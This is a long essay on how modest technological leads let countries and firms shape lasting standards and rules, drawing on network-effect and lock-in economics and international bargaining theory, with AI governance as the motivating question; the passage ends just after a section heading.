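# How modest technological leads shape lasting rules, and whether an AI lead could

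## What a technological lead can buy short of dominance

Countries and firms that develop a technology first often have a large say in the rules everyone else later follows when using it. These rules may be technical, like the width of a railway track, or govern conduct, like the purposes for which the buyer of a reactor may run it. Occasionally the leader can force its rules on others. More often it can't, but its rivals adopt them anyway and keep them after catching up. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied how this happens for decades, mostly in telecommunications, trade and arms control, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence.

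Suppose two neighbouring countries are building railways. If the first can occupy the second, it can dictate the width of the second's track for as long as its army stays. Without such an army, it can still influence the choice if it has a ten-year start and a few thousand kilometres of track. The second country would prefer a wider gauge and is free to build one, but every train would then have to stop at the border while people moved the freight to other wagons. It therefore lays the narrower track. Twenty years later, the second country may have the bigger network and the better engines, but both countries will probably still use the first one's gauge.

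The army is a small version of what writers on AI, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as enough to achieve complete world domination. It adds that what qualifies depends on the holder's situation, so a weapon that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than being able to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack, now and later. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, writes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficient lead would bring this advantage. The country with the ten-year start has a much smaller, modest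 lead. A modest lead is an advantage in capability or deployment that rivals can expect to close, and that does not let the leader impose its will on them in the meantime.

### Why rivals accept terms they did not want

The neighbour lays the narrower track because of what economists call a network effect, the gain to each user of a technology when others use it too. Grewal (2003), in *Network Power and Globalization*, treats this as a form of power. A widely used standard is worth more simply because it gives access to more people, and as it spreads it makes incompatible local standards unviable. People then choose to switch, but the choice is only formally free, because the dominant standard is the only option that still works. This can happen without anyone intending it or making threats. Grewal's examples include learning English and joining the World Trade Organization.

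A second route is intentional. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber (2000) argues that some states that voluntarily join an arrangement end up worse off than before it existed, contrary to the common view that voluntary arrangements must benefit all their members. The losers stay in because the winners have "go-it-alone power": many of the winners would still benefit if the losers opted out, so the losers cannot restore the old situation by refusing. In an invented example, a country gets a benefit of 10 from the existing situation. Two larger neighbours then set up a bloc, which they will run with or without it. The country now gets 4 outside the bloc, or 7 inside it on the neighbours' terms. It joins without being coerced in the ordinary sense, but is 3 worse off than it was before the bloc.

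Gruber's evidence comes from the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary unification, where the strong parties had large economies rather than better technology, so applying his argument to technological leads requires an inference. That inference seems reasonable where the leader's system is useful without the follower, and poor where the system can't work without the follower's participation. Both accounts also depend on the follower's alternatives staying bad. A gateway is a converter that lets incompatible systems work together, such as a wagon whose axles adjust to both rail gauges. It makes staying apart easier for the follower and so weakens the leader's bargaining power.

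Lock-in occurs when switching costs or network effects keep a choice in place even if users would now prefer something else. Much of the difficulty of switching comes from the installed base, the users and equipment already committed to the technology. Lock-in is the main reason to think a short lead could have lasting effects, and economists have modelled in some detail when it occurs.

A leader may also have agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which questions and proposals others must respond to. The idea comes from the study of domestic politics. As Baumgartner recounts in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that no political conflict is deeper than the one over which issues to contest, and two years later Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew attention to the issues that never reach the agenda. A firm or government that has already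 built the technology knows which problems come up in practice, and it usually has a draft ready while others are still forming their views. Rejecting that draft may mean writing another, but this is less of a burden than unloading trains, so the leader's hold is weaker than the railway's.

### Specifications, institutions and rules of use

The word "standard" causes confusion in this subject because people use it for very different things. The two formal definitions below are narrow, and Microsoft Windows meets neither. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), in the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) online vocabulary, requires a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". An older guide from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (1976), distinguished a technical specification, which sets out the characteristics of a product or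 service, from a standard, which also needs the general approval of all the interests it affects.

In practice it plainly is one, and Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, use the word more broadly. They describe four ways in which product standards come about:

- One public agency with sole authority writes a specification and imposes it through regulation or public purchasing.
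- Several public agencies write competing specifications and one wins acceptance, for example because that agency controls entry to the market producers most want.
- Private firms compete until one specification dominates, as with Windows or the Blu-ray disc.
- Interested parties negotiate a specification in a private body that everyone recognises as the proper forum.

Competition produces a de facto standard, which prevails through use without a formal decision. Negotiation in a recognised body produces a committee standard, which that body adopts by its own procedure. Both count as standards when judging a leader's influence, because both are agreed specifications that let products or practices work together or be compared. An agency can win because of its country's market alone, without any technical lead.

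People tend to confuse technical specifications, control of institutions, and governance rules. A technical specification settles how machines connect. For example, a bank card has a fixed size and a magnetic strip in a fixed place so that any card reader will take it. A seat on the committee that decides whether those dimensions change is a share in the control of an institution. The bank's conditions, which settle what the holder may do with the card and who pays after a theft, are a governance rule. Whoever first worked out the dimensions may have shaped every card in the world without gaining any influence over the conditions of use, or even a vote on the next version.

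Success with the specification doesn't secure the rest, partly because an author no longer controls a specification once it is published. Anyone may build to it, and the more firms do, the more of them want a say in how it changes. They get that say at bodies like ISO and the IEC, which Büthe and Mattli credit with about 80 percent of all international product standards. There, working groups of experts draft the text and a supermajority must approve it. Technical strength helps in the drafting, but a country also needs people who know the procedure and a position that its own industry has agreed on beforehand.

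A survey of firms in five countries that Büthe and Mattli ran in 2001 and 2002 offers some evidence that technological strength and influence over international standards are separate assets. 87 percent of respondents from US firms and 95 percent of those from European firms agreed that standards would increasingly be developed internationally. Most Europeans also said that standards *should* be developed first and foremost at that level, while the Americans split almost evenly. Büthe and Mattli explain the difference by how well a country's own standards institutions fit the international ones. If they are right, a country can be strong in technology and still expect to lose ground when decisions move to ISO and the IEC in Geneva.

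Counts of committee posts are also limited evidence of influence over standards. *Technical Standards* (Galante and Feldman 2025), an essay urging Washington to treat standards as an instrument of foreign policy, reports that China gained 233 leadership positions at ISO between 2013 and 2023 while the United States lost 139. The figures show a real change in who staffs the institution, but they don't show whose specifications passed, or whether those differed from what other members would have written. Galante and Feldman also suggest that with enough influence over routing standards or control protocols, China could isolate Taiwan from the internet without cutting a cable. I find no mechanism for this in their essay, and writing a routing standard does not by itself give anyone access to the equipment that runs it. In their main example of actual intrusion, the Chinese military campaign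 known as Volt Typhoon, the attackers got into American infrastructure through outdated routers and unsecured entry points, which is a reason to have security standards regardless of who writes them.

Turning a specification into a governance rule is harder still. Büthe and Mattli stress that compliance with a standard is voluntary until a law uses the standard as its technical basis. This happens often, partly because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base regulations that affect market access on international standards wherever possible. But a legislature or regulator in each market still has to make the specification mandatory, and the technological leader may have no standing with either.

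### Agreeing on a rule and keeping to it

During the great Baltimore fire of the early twentieth century, fire companies came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York to help, but they mostly stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli use the story to show why standards are useful. It also shows that a missing standard can be a coordination problem. Every city would have been glad of a common coupling, though each would have preferred its own so that others had to buy the new hoses. Once they had agreed on one, they would not have needed inspectors to enforce it, because no city gained anything from having a different coupling.

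Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, built a theory of international regimes on the contrast between coordination and collaboration problems. In coordination problems, the parties want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about which of several alternatives is best. Stein's examples include product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic. In collaboration problems, each party's own interest leads it away from a result that all would prefer. For example, when two states agree to limit their missiles, each wants the other to comply but does best if it quietly builds a few more. Stein put strategic arms limitation in this class, along with the International Coffee Agreement, which shared out a market.

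Stein holds that coordination is self-enforcing, by which he means that breaking the rule immediately harms the violator, and that the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from anyone's reaction to it. For example, a city that buys the wrong hose has a hose that doesn't fit. If the only deterrent is that others may retaliate next year, the agreement is not self-enforcing in his sense, although some economists would call it so. Collaboration is not self-enforcing in this sense, so it needs a way to monitor for cheating and make members comply.

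A head start helps a great deal in the first kind of problem. Once the leader has visibly committed itself, by laying the track or shipping the product, a follower that wants to connect does best to match it, and each one that does makes the choice easier for the next, so the leader doesn't have to punish anyone. Where each party gains by breaking the rule, going first does little good and may do harm, since a leader that restrains itself before its rivals do gives them an advantage. It also doesn't help much that others have already joined, because a cheat may gain more when more parties hold back. A lead can still help in these cases by providing a means of enforcement. A leader that has something others need can refuse to sell it to those who won't accept inspection. This takes a different sort of advantage from having the first draft or the most users, and it lasts only while buyers have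 no other supplier.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks this way of sorting problems is a mistake. He argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with a bargaining problem, because there are nearly always many ways to write an arms treaty or a trade deal and states disagree about which they want. Most attempts then face a problem of monitoring and enforcement, though he allows that a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, may largely enforce themselves. He also argues, with a formal model, that the two stages interact, because a deal the parties expect to live with for longer is easier to enforce but gives each more reason to hold out for better terms.

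This looks right to me as a description of treaties, and it makes the distinction more useful because we can then ask which stage a given lead helps with. A leader may get the text it wants, but the agreement may still fail because nobody can check compliance. If Fearon is right about hard bargaining, rivals will be least willing to let a leader quickly settle the rules that are expected to last longest.

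People use the word "standards" for agreements that address two different kinds of problem, as Abbott and Snidal (2000) show in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. Some deal with network effects, where the parties need to coordinate. Others deal with harms that one party imposes on others, such as pollution, where each would rather the others bore the burden of stopping. AI has examples of both. Developers who settle on a common format for connecting a model to other software have little reason to depart from it in secret, but a developer that promises to test a model for dangerous abilities, and to hold it back if it finds them, may have a strong reason to break that promise in secret. Galante and Feldman observe that a vendor can call its AI model "resilient" or "safe" and that no one has an authoritative way to verify the claim.

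### Three tests of a leader's influence

When a technology spreads and some rules spread with it, it is easy to give the country that was ahead at the time too much credit for both. Three questions help to judge how much credit it deserves.

Adoption of the leader's terms by rivals is stronger evidence of the leader's influence than adoption by allies and dependent customers, who may have had other reasons to go along. Stein points out that writers describe the mid-nineteenth century as an era of free trade although the United States and Russia took no part, and that the American-led economic order after 1945 left out the Soviet bloc. Both were real systems of rules, but neither included the powers whose adoption would have been most informative. Adoption should also mean following the terms in practice, because a state can easily sign a declaration without doing so.

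To judge whether a leader's terms outlasted its lead, one has to look at what followers do once they have an equally good product of their own. Before then, they may be accepting the rules only because they come with the best product available. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane asks the same question about the world economy, whose institutions took shape under American leadership after the Second World War and had to carry on as American preponderance declined. But that lead was far from modest, and anything that survived it had a long time to become established. For a lead of a year or two, one also needs to know roughly when it ended, and people often disagree about that.

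The hardest question to answer is whether the terms differed from what the followers would have chosen for themselves, because the answer depends on something that didn't happen. Stein notes that a common standard may simply reflect harmonious interests, and suggests the adoption of a common calendar as a possible case. If everyone wanted roughly the same rule, the leader did little more than save them time. The railway neighbour is a clear case of influence only because it wanted a wider gauge. The best evidence is a rival proposal made before the rule was settled, a recorded objection, or money that a follower spent on converting. What followers say afterwards is weaker evidence, since by then they have built their own systems around the leader's choice and may have come to prefer it.

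## How early adoption can fix a standard in place

In the railway example, the second country gives up its wider gauge because the first country's track already carries the traffic. In the 1980s, economists began to work out how big a head start must be to have that effect and what can undo it.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) explains where network effects come from. The plainest case is the telephone, since its value to each subscriber depends directly on how many other people have one. The effect can also be indirect. A computer's owner may gain nothing directly from someone in the next office having the same model, but if many people own that model, more firms will write programs for it.

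Switching costs are different from network effects, although people often confuse the two. A typist who changes to a new keyboard layout has to retrain whether or not anyone else types. A telephone subscriber who moves to an incompatible network may find the new handset easy to use but have nobody to call. A rival trying to displace a leader can compensate typists one at a time for the weeks they lose to retraining, but it can't do much for the subscriber without also moving the people she calls.

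### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, built the model that most later writers start from. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives an early version, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is the published one. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

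There are two types of adopter in equal numbers. R-types have a natural taste for A and S-types for B. Each type's payoff is a fixed value for the technology itself, plus a benefit for every earlier adopter of the same technology. With nA and nB standing for the numbers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (aR is larger than bR) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
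| S-type (bS is larger than aS) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

An S-type will go against her own taste and choose A when aS + s·nA is larger than bS + s·nB. Rearranging this gives

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

The left side is A's lead in users. The right side is how much more an S-type values B itself than A, divided by the benefit she gets from each earlier adopter. Suppose she values B itself at 10 more than A, and each earlier adopter is worth 0.2 to her. She will then choose A once it is more than 50 adopters ahead. R-types were already choosing A, so from that point everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. Similarly, if B leads by more than (aR − bR) / r, R-types switch to B and everyone chooses B.

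Between the barriers, each type chooses according to its own taste, so the gap rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does. Nobody knows in what order people's old machines will wear out, so to an observer the gap follows a random walk, like a running tally of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Arthur shows that if adopters keep arriving, the gap will eventually hit one barrier or the other with probability one. An observer who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs still can't predict which, because the outcome depends on the order of arrival, an example of what Arthur calls "historical small events".

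Once the gap is past a barrier, modest subsidies no longer change which technology people choose. If A is 80 users ahead in the example, its lead adds 16 to its value for an S-type, who prefers B itself by 10. A government would have to pay her more than 6 to choose B, and that amount rises with every further adopter of A. Arthur therefore advises governments that favour one technology to support it at the outset.

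This kind of lock-in depends on a technology becoming more attractive as it spreads, and many technologies don't. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. When such a technology gets far enough ahead, it becomes the worse choice, so new adopters choose its rival and the two end up sharing the market. They can also share it if the benefits of adoption level off early enough.

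### What a head start is worth

Put the barriers at plus and minus N, with N = 50, and give A a head start of k = 30 adopters. If later arrivals are evenly split, the next one is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap, so A's chance of winning from any gap is the average of its chances from the two neighbouring gaps. A quantity with that property must lie on a straight line. This line runs from 0 at −N, where B has won, to 1 at +N, where A has. A's chance of winning is therefore

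(N + k) / 2N = (50 + 30) / 100 = 80%

Now let later adopters lean slightly towards the rival, so that 52 in every 100 prefer B and 48 prefer A. The line becomes a curve. The formula comes from an old problem about a gambler who plays until either he or the house is broke, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, applies it to this case. If p is the share of arrivals who prefer A and q the share who prefer B, A's chance of winning is

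(1 − (q/p)^(N+k)) / (1 − (q/p)^(2N))

Here q/p is 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. Its 80th power is about 604 and its 100th about 2,994, so the chance is roughly 603/2,993, or 20%. The same formula gives the rest of this table, which shows the leader's chance of winning with the barriers at plus and minus 50:

| Later adopters, rival to leader | No head start | Head start of 30 | Head start of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
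| 50 to 50 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 51 to 49 | 12% | 44% | 82% |
| 52 to 48 | 2% | 20% | 67% |
| 55 to 45 | under 0.1% | 2% | 37% |

A small lasting disadvantage can undo a large head start because its effect grows with each new adopter. If adopters split evenly and the leader starts 30 ahead, it takes 1,600 further adopters on average for the gap to reach a barrier. If 52 of every 100 adopters chose the rival instead, the rival would gain an average of 64 adopters on the leader over that many arrivals, more than twice the original head start.

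The right-hand column shows why a leader might still hold on. With a lead of 45, it needs a net gain of only five more adopters, so the lean has little time to take effect. Moving the barrier closer also helps the leader. If each earlier adopter were worth 0.5 to an S-type instead of 0.2, her barrier would be at 20, and a head start of 30 would already have won. We can therefore learn very little from the length of a lead in months alone. We also need to know how many users it brought in, how much later users care about using the same thing as them, and how much those later users would have preferred something else.

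Arthur thinks a brief lead decided at least one important case. On his account, petrol cars gained their edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol cars and produced them in quantity, and steam never recovered. The timing fits the model well. The claim that steam might have been as good or better with equal development is less certain because it rests on engineering estimates for cars that nobody built, and Arthur advises caution about these estimates. Cowan (1990) makes a similar argument in *Nuclear Power Reactors* about light-water reactors, which had a head start from their use in American submarines.

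### Expectations and sponsors

In Arthur's model, adopters look only at what others have already chosen, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. He notes that expectations about later adopters can strengthen lock-in, since expecting a technology to win is reason enough to adopt it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how such expectations affect a switch from an old standard to a new one.

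Farrell and Saloner's 1985 paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, considers firms that all use an old standard and could move to a new one. Suppose each of two firms gets 10 from the old standard, 12 if both switch, and 4 if it switches alone. If they decide in turn and know each other's payoffs, both will switch. The second firm would rather follow than stay behind alone, and the first knows this, so it switches. But if neither is sure that the other likes the new standard, each may wait for the other to move, and both may stay on the old standard even though both would gain from leaving it. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

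Farrell and Saloner's later model, in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), produces inertia in another way. Users arrive over time, and the earlier ones already have equipment for the old standard. The first people to choose the new standard have a small network until others join them, so they bear most of the burden of the change while later users get most of the benefit. Newcomers may therefore keep choosing the old standard even when a full change would be worthwhile.

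The market may also change standards too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. Newcomers who switch strand the people who bought the old equipment, and they have no reason to take that loss into account. An installed base therefore protects the leader only while newcomers still want to join it.

A leader and its rival can both try to influence new buyers. A leader that briefly cuts its prices while a rival is looking for its first users may keep the rival out permanently. The rival can announce its product before it is ready, so that some buyers wait for it instead of joining the leader's users.

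Someone has to pay for price cuts like these. In this literature, a sponsor is a party that has property rights in a technology and can therefore afford to invest in its spread. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, model sponsors who take early losses in the hope of profiting once their standard has won. In their model, when neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better now is likely to win. If only one has a sponsor, it can win even if it is worse. When both have sponsors, the one that will be better later has the advantage, because early buyers can foresee which one later buyers will choose and want to be on the same network.

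This last result implies that a modest leader may gain little from being ahead today if its rivals have money and buyers expect them to overtake it. But the result depends on buyers forecasting correctly and on sponsors setting prices as the theory requires. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested a version with one sponsor in a laboratory and found mixed support for the model, although the buyers behaved much as it predicted.

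A smaller firm may also be able to stop the leader from pulling away. In a model by Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009), firms of similar size make their products compatible, but a firm that gets far enough ahead may break compatibility to exploit its larger customer base. The smaller firm then cuts prices until the gap closes and compatibility is again in both firms' interest. This works only if network effects are not too strong.

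### The quarrel over the typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of his typewriter so that the bars for most words would come up from different directions and jam less often. Remington, then a sewing machine maker, built about a thousand of these typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, schools taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. Jamming stopped being a concern long ago, but most office keyboards still use QWERTY. Arthur mentions that August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 was reportedly 35 percent faster, but it never caught on.

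The economic historian Paul David made the story of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985 in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* sets out his three conditions for lock-in. The parts of a system must depend on each other, as keyboards and trained typists do. The system must become cheaper or more valuable for each user as it spreads. And the investment, here the typists' training, must be hard to reverse. David concluded that the market had settled on the wrong layout.

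Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing trials in *The Fable of the Keys* and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. The best-known evidence for the Dvorak layout was a 1944 US Navy study that compared typists retrained on Dvorak with typists given more practice on QWERTY. The two groups were not comparable at the start. The Navy also measured the Dvorak typists' progress using their speeds on the first and last days, but for the QWERTY typists it used average speeds over the first four days and the last four. If typists improve steadily, averaging raises the starting speed and lowers the final one, which understates the QWERTY group's progress. Dvorak, the layout's designer, apparently had some part in overseeing the study (Interesting Thing of the Day, *The Dvorak keyboard layout*).

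In 1956 Earle Strong ran another trial for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. With ten typists in each group, he found Dvorak no more efficient and advised that retraining would cost too much. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias against it, and the economist Ricard Torres argued in 2013 that the layout does have definite advantages. Neither trial could settle whether Dvorak is better, but they do show that a large advantage is not an established fact. The early papers on lock-in came close to treating it as one.

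In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis went on to separate three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier events:

- First degree: an early choice persists, but no better one was available. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right.
- Second degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People regret it, although they made no mistake given the information they had.
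- Third degree: the choice is worse, people could have known this, and there was a feasible way to get the better result.

They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they think convincing cases of it are very hard to find. They reason that a much better alternative is worth a lot of money to its owner, who can use some of that money to pay people to switch. Much of what Arthur describes would be second degree at most. He says himself that the most common real case is a technology that people adopted for sound reasons but that later stopped suiting them, like the programming language FORTRAN.

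Whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard makes little difference to a leader's influence, however. A choice of the first degree can last as long as one of the third, and if rivals wanted something else, the leader has still got its way. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument matters here because it limits what lock-in can hold in place. If people will go to the trouble of leaving a standard that serves them badly, an early lead should be most durable where the alternatives are nearly as good as each other. The barrier formula supports this, since a small taste gap puts the barrier close to the starting line. A leader may therefore find it much harder to fix a standard that its rivals care strongly about than one like a keyboard layout.

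### How a settled choice reopens

A gateway reduces what users give up by choosing the less popular technology. Arthur notes that barriers still appear when the payoff from one technology also depends on how many people use the other. Suppose a converter gives B's users 80 percent of the benefit of being connected to A's users, and does the same for A's users in return. An additional user of A is then worth only 0.04 more to someone on A than to someone on B, instead of 0.2. In the example above, this moves the barrier from 50 to 250. If later adopters are evenly split, a technology with a head start of 30 now wins only 56 percent of the time.

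In the early electricity industry, direct current had a head start in American cities, and its customers had motors and wiring that alternating current could not supply. The rotary converter, a machine that turns one kind of current into the other, let a company generate alternating current at a large distant plant and still serve those customers. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (first published in English in 1988), argue that the converter helped alternating current replace direct current between 1890 and 1910. Companies no longer had to persuade everybody to replace their equipment at once, which had been the hardest part of introducing alternating current. Owners could keep using their direct-current equipment for years, but it no longer gave them a reason to keep building the direct-current system.

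*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that converters have costs of their own. A rival that can't afford a good converter, or can't get the information to build one, still faces the original barrier. A leader that wants to keep its position therefore has a reason to make converters hard to build.

A new generation of technology can reopen the choice without any converter. VHS won the market for home video recorders, and its users built up large collections of tapes, but these didn't help it much once DVDs arrived, because everyone who wanted the better picture had to buy a new machine anyway. In Arthur's terms, a new generation moves the gap back towards zero, although a leader can keep part of its advantage by making the new product work with the old one. Mobile telephony has gone through several such generations.

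A standard may outlast the lead of the firms behind it. Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago (2022), in *Patents that Match your Standards*, compared the wording of 21.5 million patents with that of more than 600,000 standards to see which listed firms were already closest to each new standard when it came out. Those firms' sales rose an average of 5.6 percent in the first year, and their market share rose 5.2 percent. The gains lasted roughly five quarters. After that, the standard gave everyone the same technical base, and other firms caught up.

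## How the side that drafts first shapes an agreement between states

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, governments can negotiate, and they may settle on a common rule before most people have chosen a technology. A head start in users then matters less, and the outcome depends more on who makes the first proposal and what happens if the others refuse it.

### A game with two good outcomes

Suppose two countries have each designed a charging plug for electric cars. Both want a common plug so that drivers can cross the border, but each would like it to be its own, which its factories already make. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Integrating theories of international regimes*, give the order in which each side ranks the possible results of such a game. It most wants the other side to give way. Next best is to give way itself, then for both to insist on their own plug, and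 worst of all is for both to switch and miss each other again. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, score results like these from 4 for the best down to 1 for the worst. The leader's score comes first in each cell:

| | Follower uses the leader's plug | Follower uses its own plug |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader uses its own plug** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Leader uses the follower's plug** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

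Once both countries use the same plug, neither wants to switch alone, since its payoff would drop to 2 or 1. That is true of either plug, so the game alone doesn't determine which one they adopt. But if the leader builds its charging stations first and can't easily replace them, the follower gets 3 by adopting the leader's plug and 2 by using its own, so it adopts the leader's. If the follower had built first, it would have got 4. The advantage goes to the first country to commit, which may not be the one that invented the better plug.

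Scores like these only rank the results, so they don't show how badly each side needs an agreement. The conference paper *International regulatory interaction* objects to the usual symmetric game for this reason. Suppose a common plug of the other side's design is worth 8 to each country, but separate plugs are worth 7 to the leader, which has a large home market, and 1 to the follower. The rankings are the same as before, but the leader now loses very little if the talks drag on, while the follower loses a great deal.

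A country may reject the other side's standard if switching would cost too much, and the two sides may then reach no agreement. Household plugs and sockets still differ even between countries that use the same voltage. Büthe and Mattli explain that a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new sockets in every building in many countries.

Both agreements in the table lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, meaning that neither side can do better unless the other does worse. The political scientist Stephen Krasner based his account of international communications on this idea. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) complained that his colleagues had concentrated on how states reach the frontier, by sharing information and monitoring one another. Well-designed institutions can help with that, but they can't settle which point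 on the frontier states reach, which he argued depends mainly on their relative power.

Krasner's cases differ in how much the stronger states needed the weaker ones. In cross-border radio broadcasting and in remote sensing, which includes photographing other countries from satellites, states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They agreed on no common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased. In telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, no state could get what it wanted alone, so states created rules. These caused little conflict at first, because the main aim was to avoid results nobody wanted, such as interference. Later, new technologies changed both what states wanted and how much power they had, and the states with more bargaining power got new rules. Krasner found that the earlier rules had not constrained them much.

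This is discouraging for a leader that hopes its terms will outlast its lead. Other scholars expect rules to be more durable. Hasenclever and colleagues describe a "hegemonic afterglow", a limited period in which inertia, habit or fear of instability preserves the rules of a state that is no longer dominant. They also describe the view that states hesitate to risk an institution because a new one is so hard to build. Krasner's evidence comes from a single sector, but technology kept changing the balance of power there, so it is a closer comparison for AI than tariff rules, for example.

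### What a take-it-or-leave-it offer is worth

A state with a modest technological lead has little power in the ordinary sense, but it may be the only party with a workable proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes the advantage this gives, using local school budgets in the United States. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the official can't change. Residents can therefore choose only between the proposal and the fallback, even if they would prefer a different amount.

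The same reasoning applies to a treaty. Two countries might be negotiating how many safety tests a new aircraft must pass before it can fly between them. The leader wants as many as possible, because its aircraft already pass them all. The follower would like 4, and dislikes one test too many as much as one too few. It has no laboratory, so if the talks fail there will be no tests. The follower would find that as bad as a treaty requiring 8 tests, since both are 4 away from what it wants. It will accept anything up to 8, so the leader proposes 8.

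A few years later the follower has a laboratory that can run 3 tests without the leader's help. Failure would now leave it only 1 away from what it wants, so it won't accept more than 5. As long as the fallback is below the follower's ideal, the rule is

largest acceptable proposal = 2 × ideal − fallback

which gives 2 × 4 − 0 = 8 in the first case and 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 in the second. If the laboratory could run all 4 tests, the leader could get nothing beyond what the follower wanted anyway. The leader's power comes entirely from the poverty of the follower's fallback, and it shrinks as the follower catches up.

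The exact figures depend on the follower disliking too many and too few equally. Romer and Rosenthal show more generally that a worse fallback never reduces what the proposer can get and usually increases it. They assume only that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. The logic also holds for dividing money. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, when the value of a worker's alternative rises from 50 to 80, the proposer's share falls from 169 to 139.

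A later change in Oregon law tested this. Until 1987, the fallback budget for a school district was often zero or very low, partly because the state calculated it from what the district had spent in 1916. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters refused a budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but Oregon law gave one body the sole right to propose a budget, whereas states negotiating an agreement can write counterproposals. A state that leads in a technology has something like the Oregon officials' monopoly only while nobody else knows enough about the technology to draft a credible alternative.

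A follower that catches up in technology may not improve its fallback straight away. Its aircraft could match the leader's and still be of little use if other countries won't let them land. Where network effects are strong, the leader can keep its bargaining power for some time after losing its technical lead.

Once the follower has its laboratory, whether the treaty keeps the 8 tests depends on how it can end or be changed. If it expires and must be renewed, the follower will now agree to 5 at most. If it continues until both sides agree to change it, the leader has no reason to accept fewer than 8, and the follower can escape the requirement only by withdrawing. Withdrawing would bring the follower from 4 away from its ideal to 1 away, so it will stay only if the harm from leaving would outweigh that improvement. A leader that expects others to catch up should therefore care at least as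 much about the clauses on renewal and withdrawal as about the number of tests.

### When the leader can make refusal worse

A leader with what Gruber calls go-it-alone power can change the fallback, meaning what happens if there is no agreement, by going ahead without the follower, whereas the official who makes the proposal in Romer and Rosenthal's model has to take the fallback as given.

Suppose the follower has its laboratory and can run 3 tests. The leader then signs an aircraft treaty with a dozen other countries, and their airports stop accepting test results from outside the group. The laboratory is still useful for domestic flights, but the follower's fallback drops from 3 to, say, 1. By the same formula, it will now accept up to 7 tests. It joins because 7 is no worse than staying out, although it was better off before the treaty.

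In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe makes a related criticism of theories that treat political institutions as voluntary cooperation for everyone's benefit. These theories assume that people who expect to lose can opt out. In domestic politics, the losers usually can't do so without emigrating. The states Gruber describes can opt out, but they can't return to the situation they had before. Moe also doubts that the winners will compensate the losers, since such bargains are hard to arrange and enforce, and the winners don't need to offer one if they can proceed without the losers' consent.

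Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions they might have been expected to resist, but disagrees with his account of why these institutions have grown in number and strength. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, later returned to the European Monetary System and the monetary union that followed it, and called flexibility perhaps the most striking feature of such arrangements. A flexible arrangement is easier to reopen when a member's position improves, so go-it-alone power may be better at bringing states into an agreement than at holding them to its original terms.

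### Who arrives at the committee prepared

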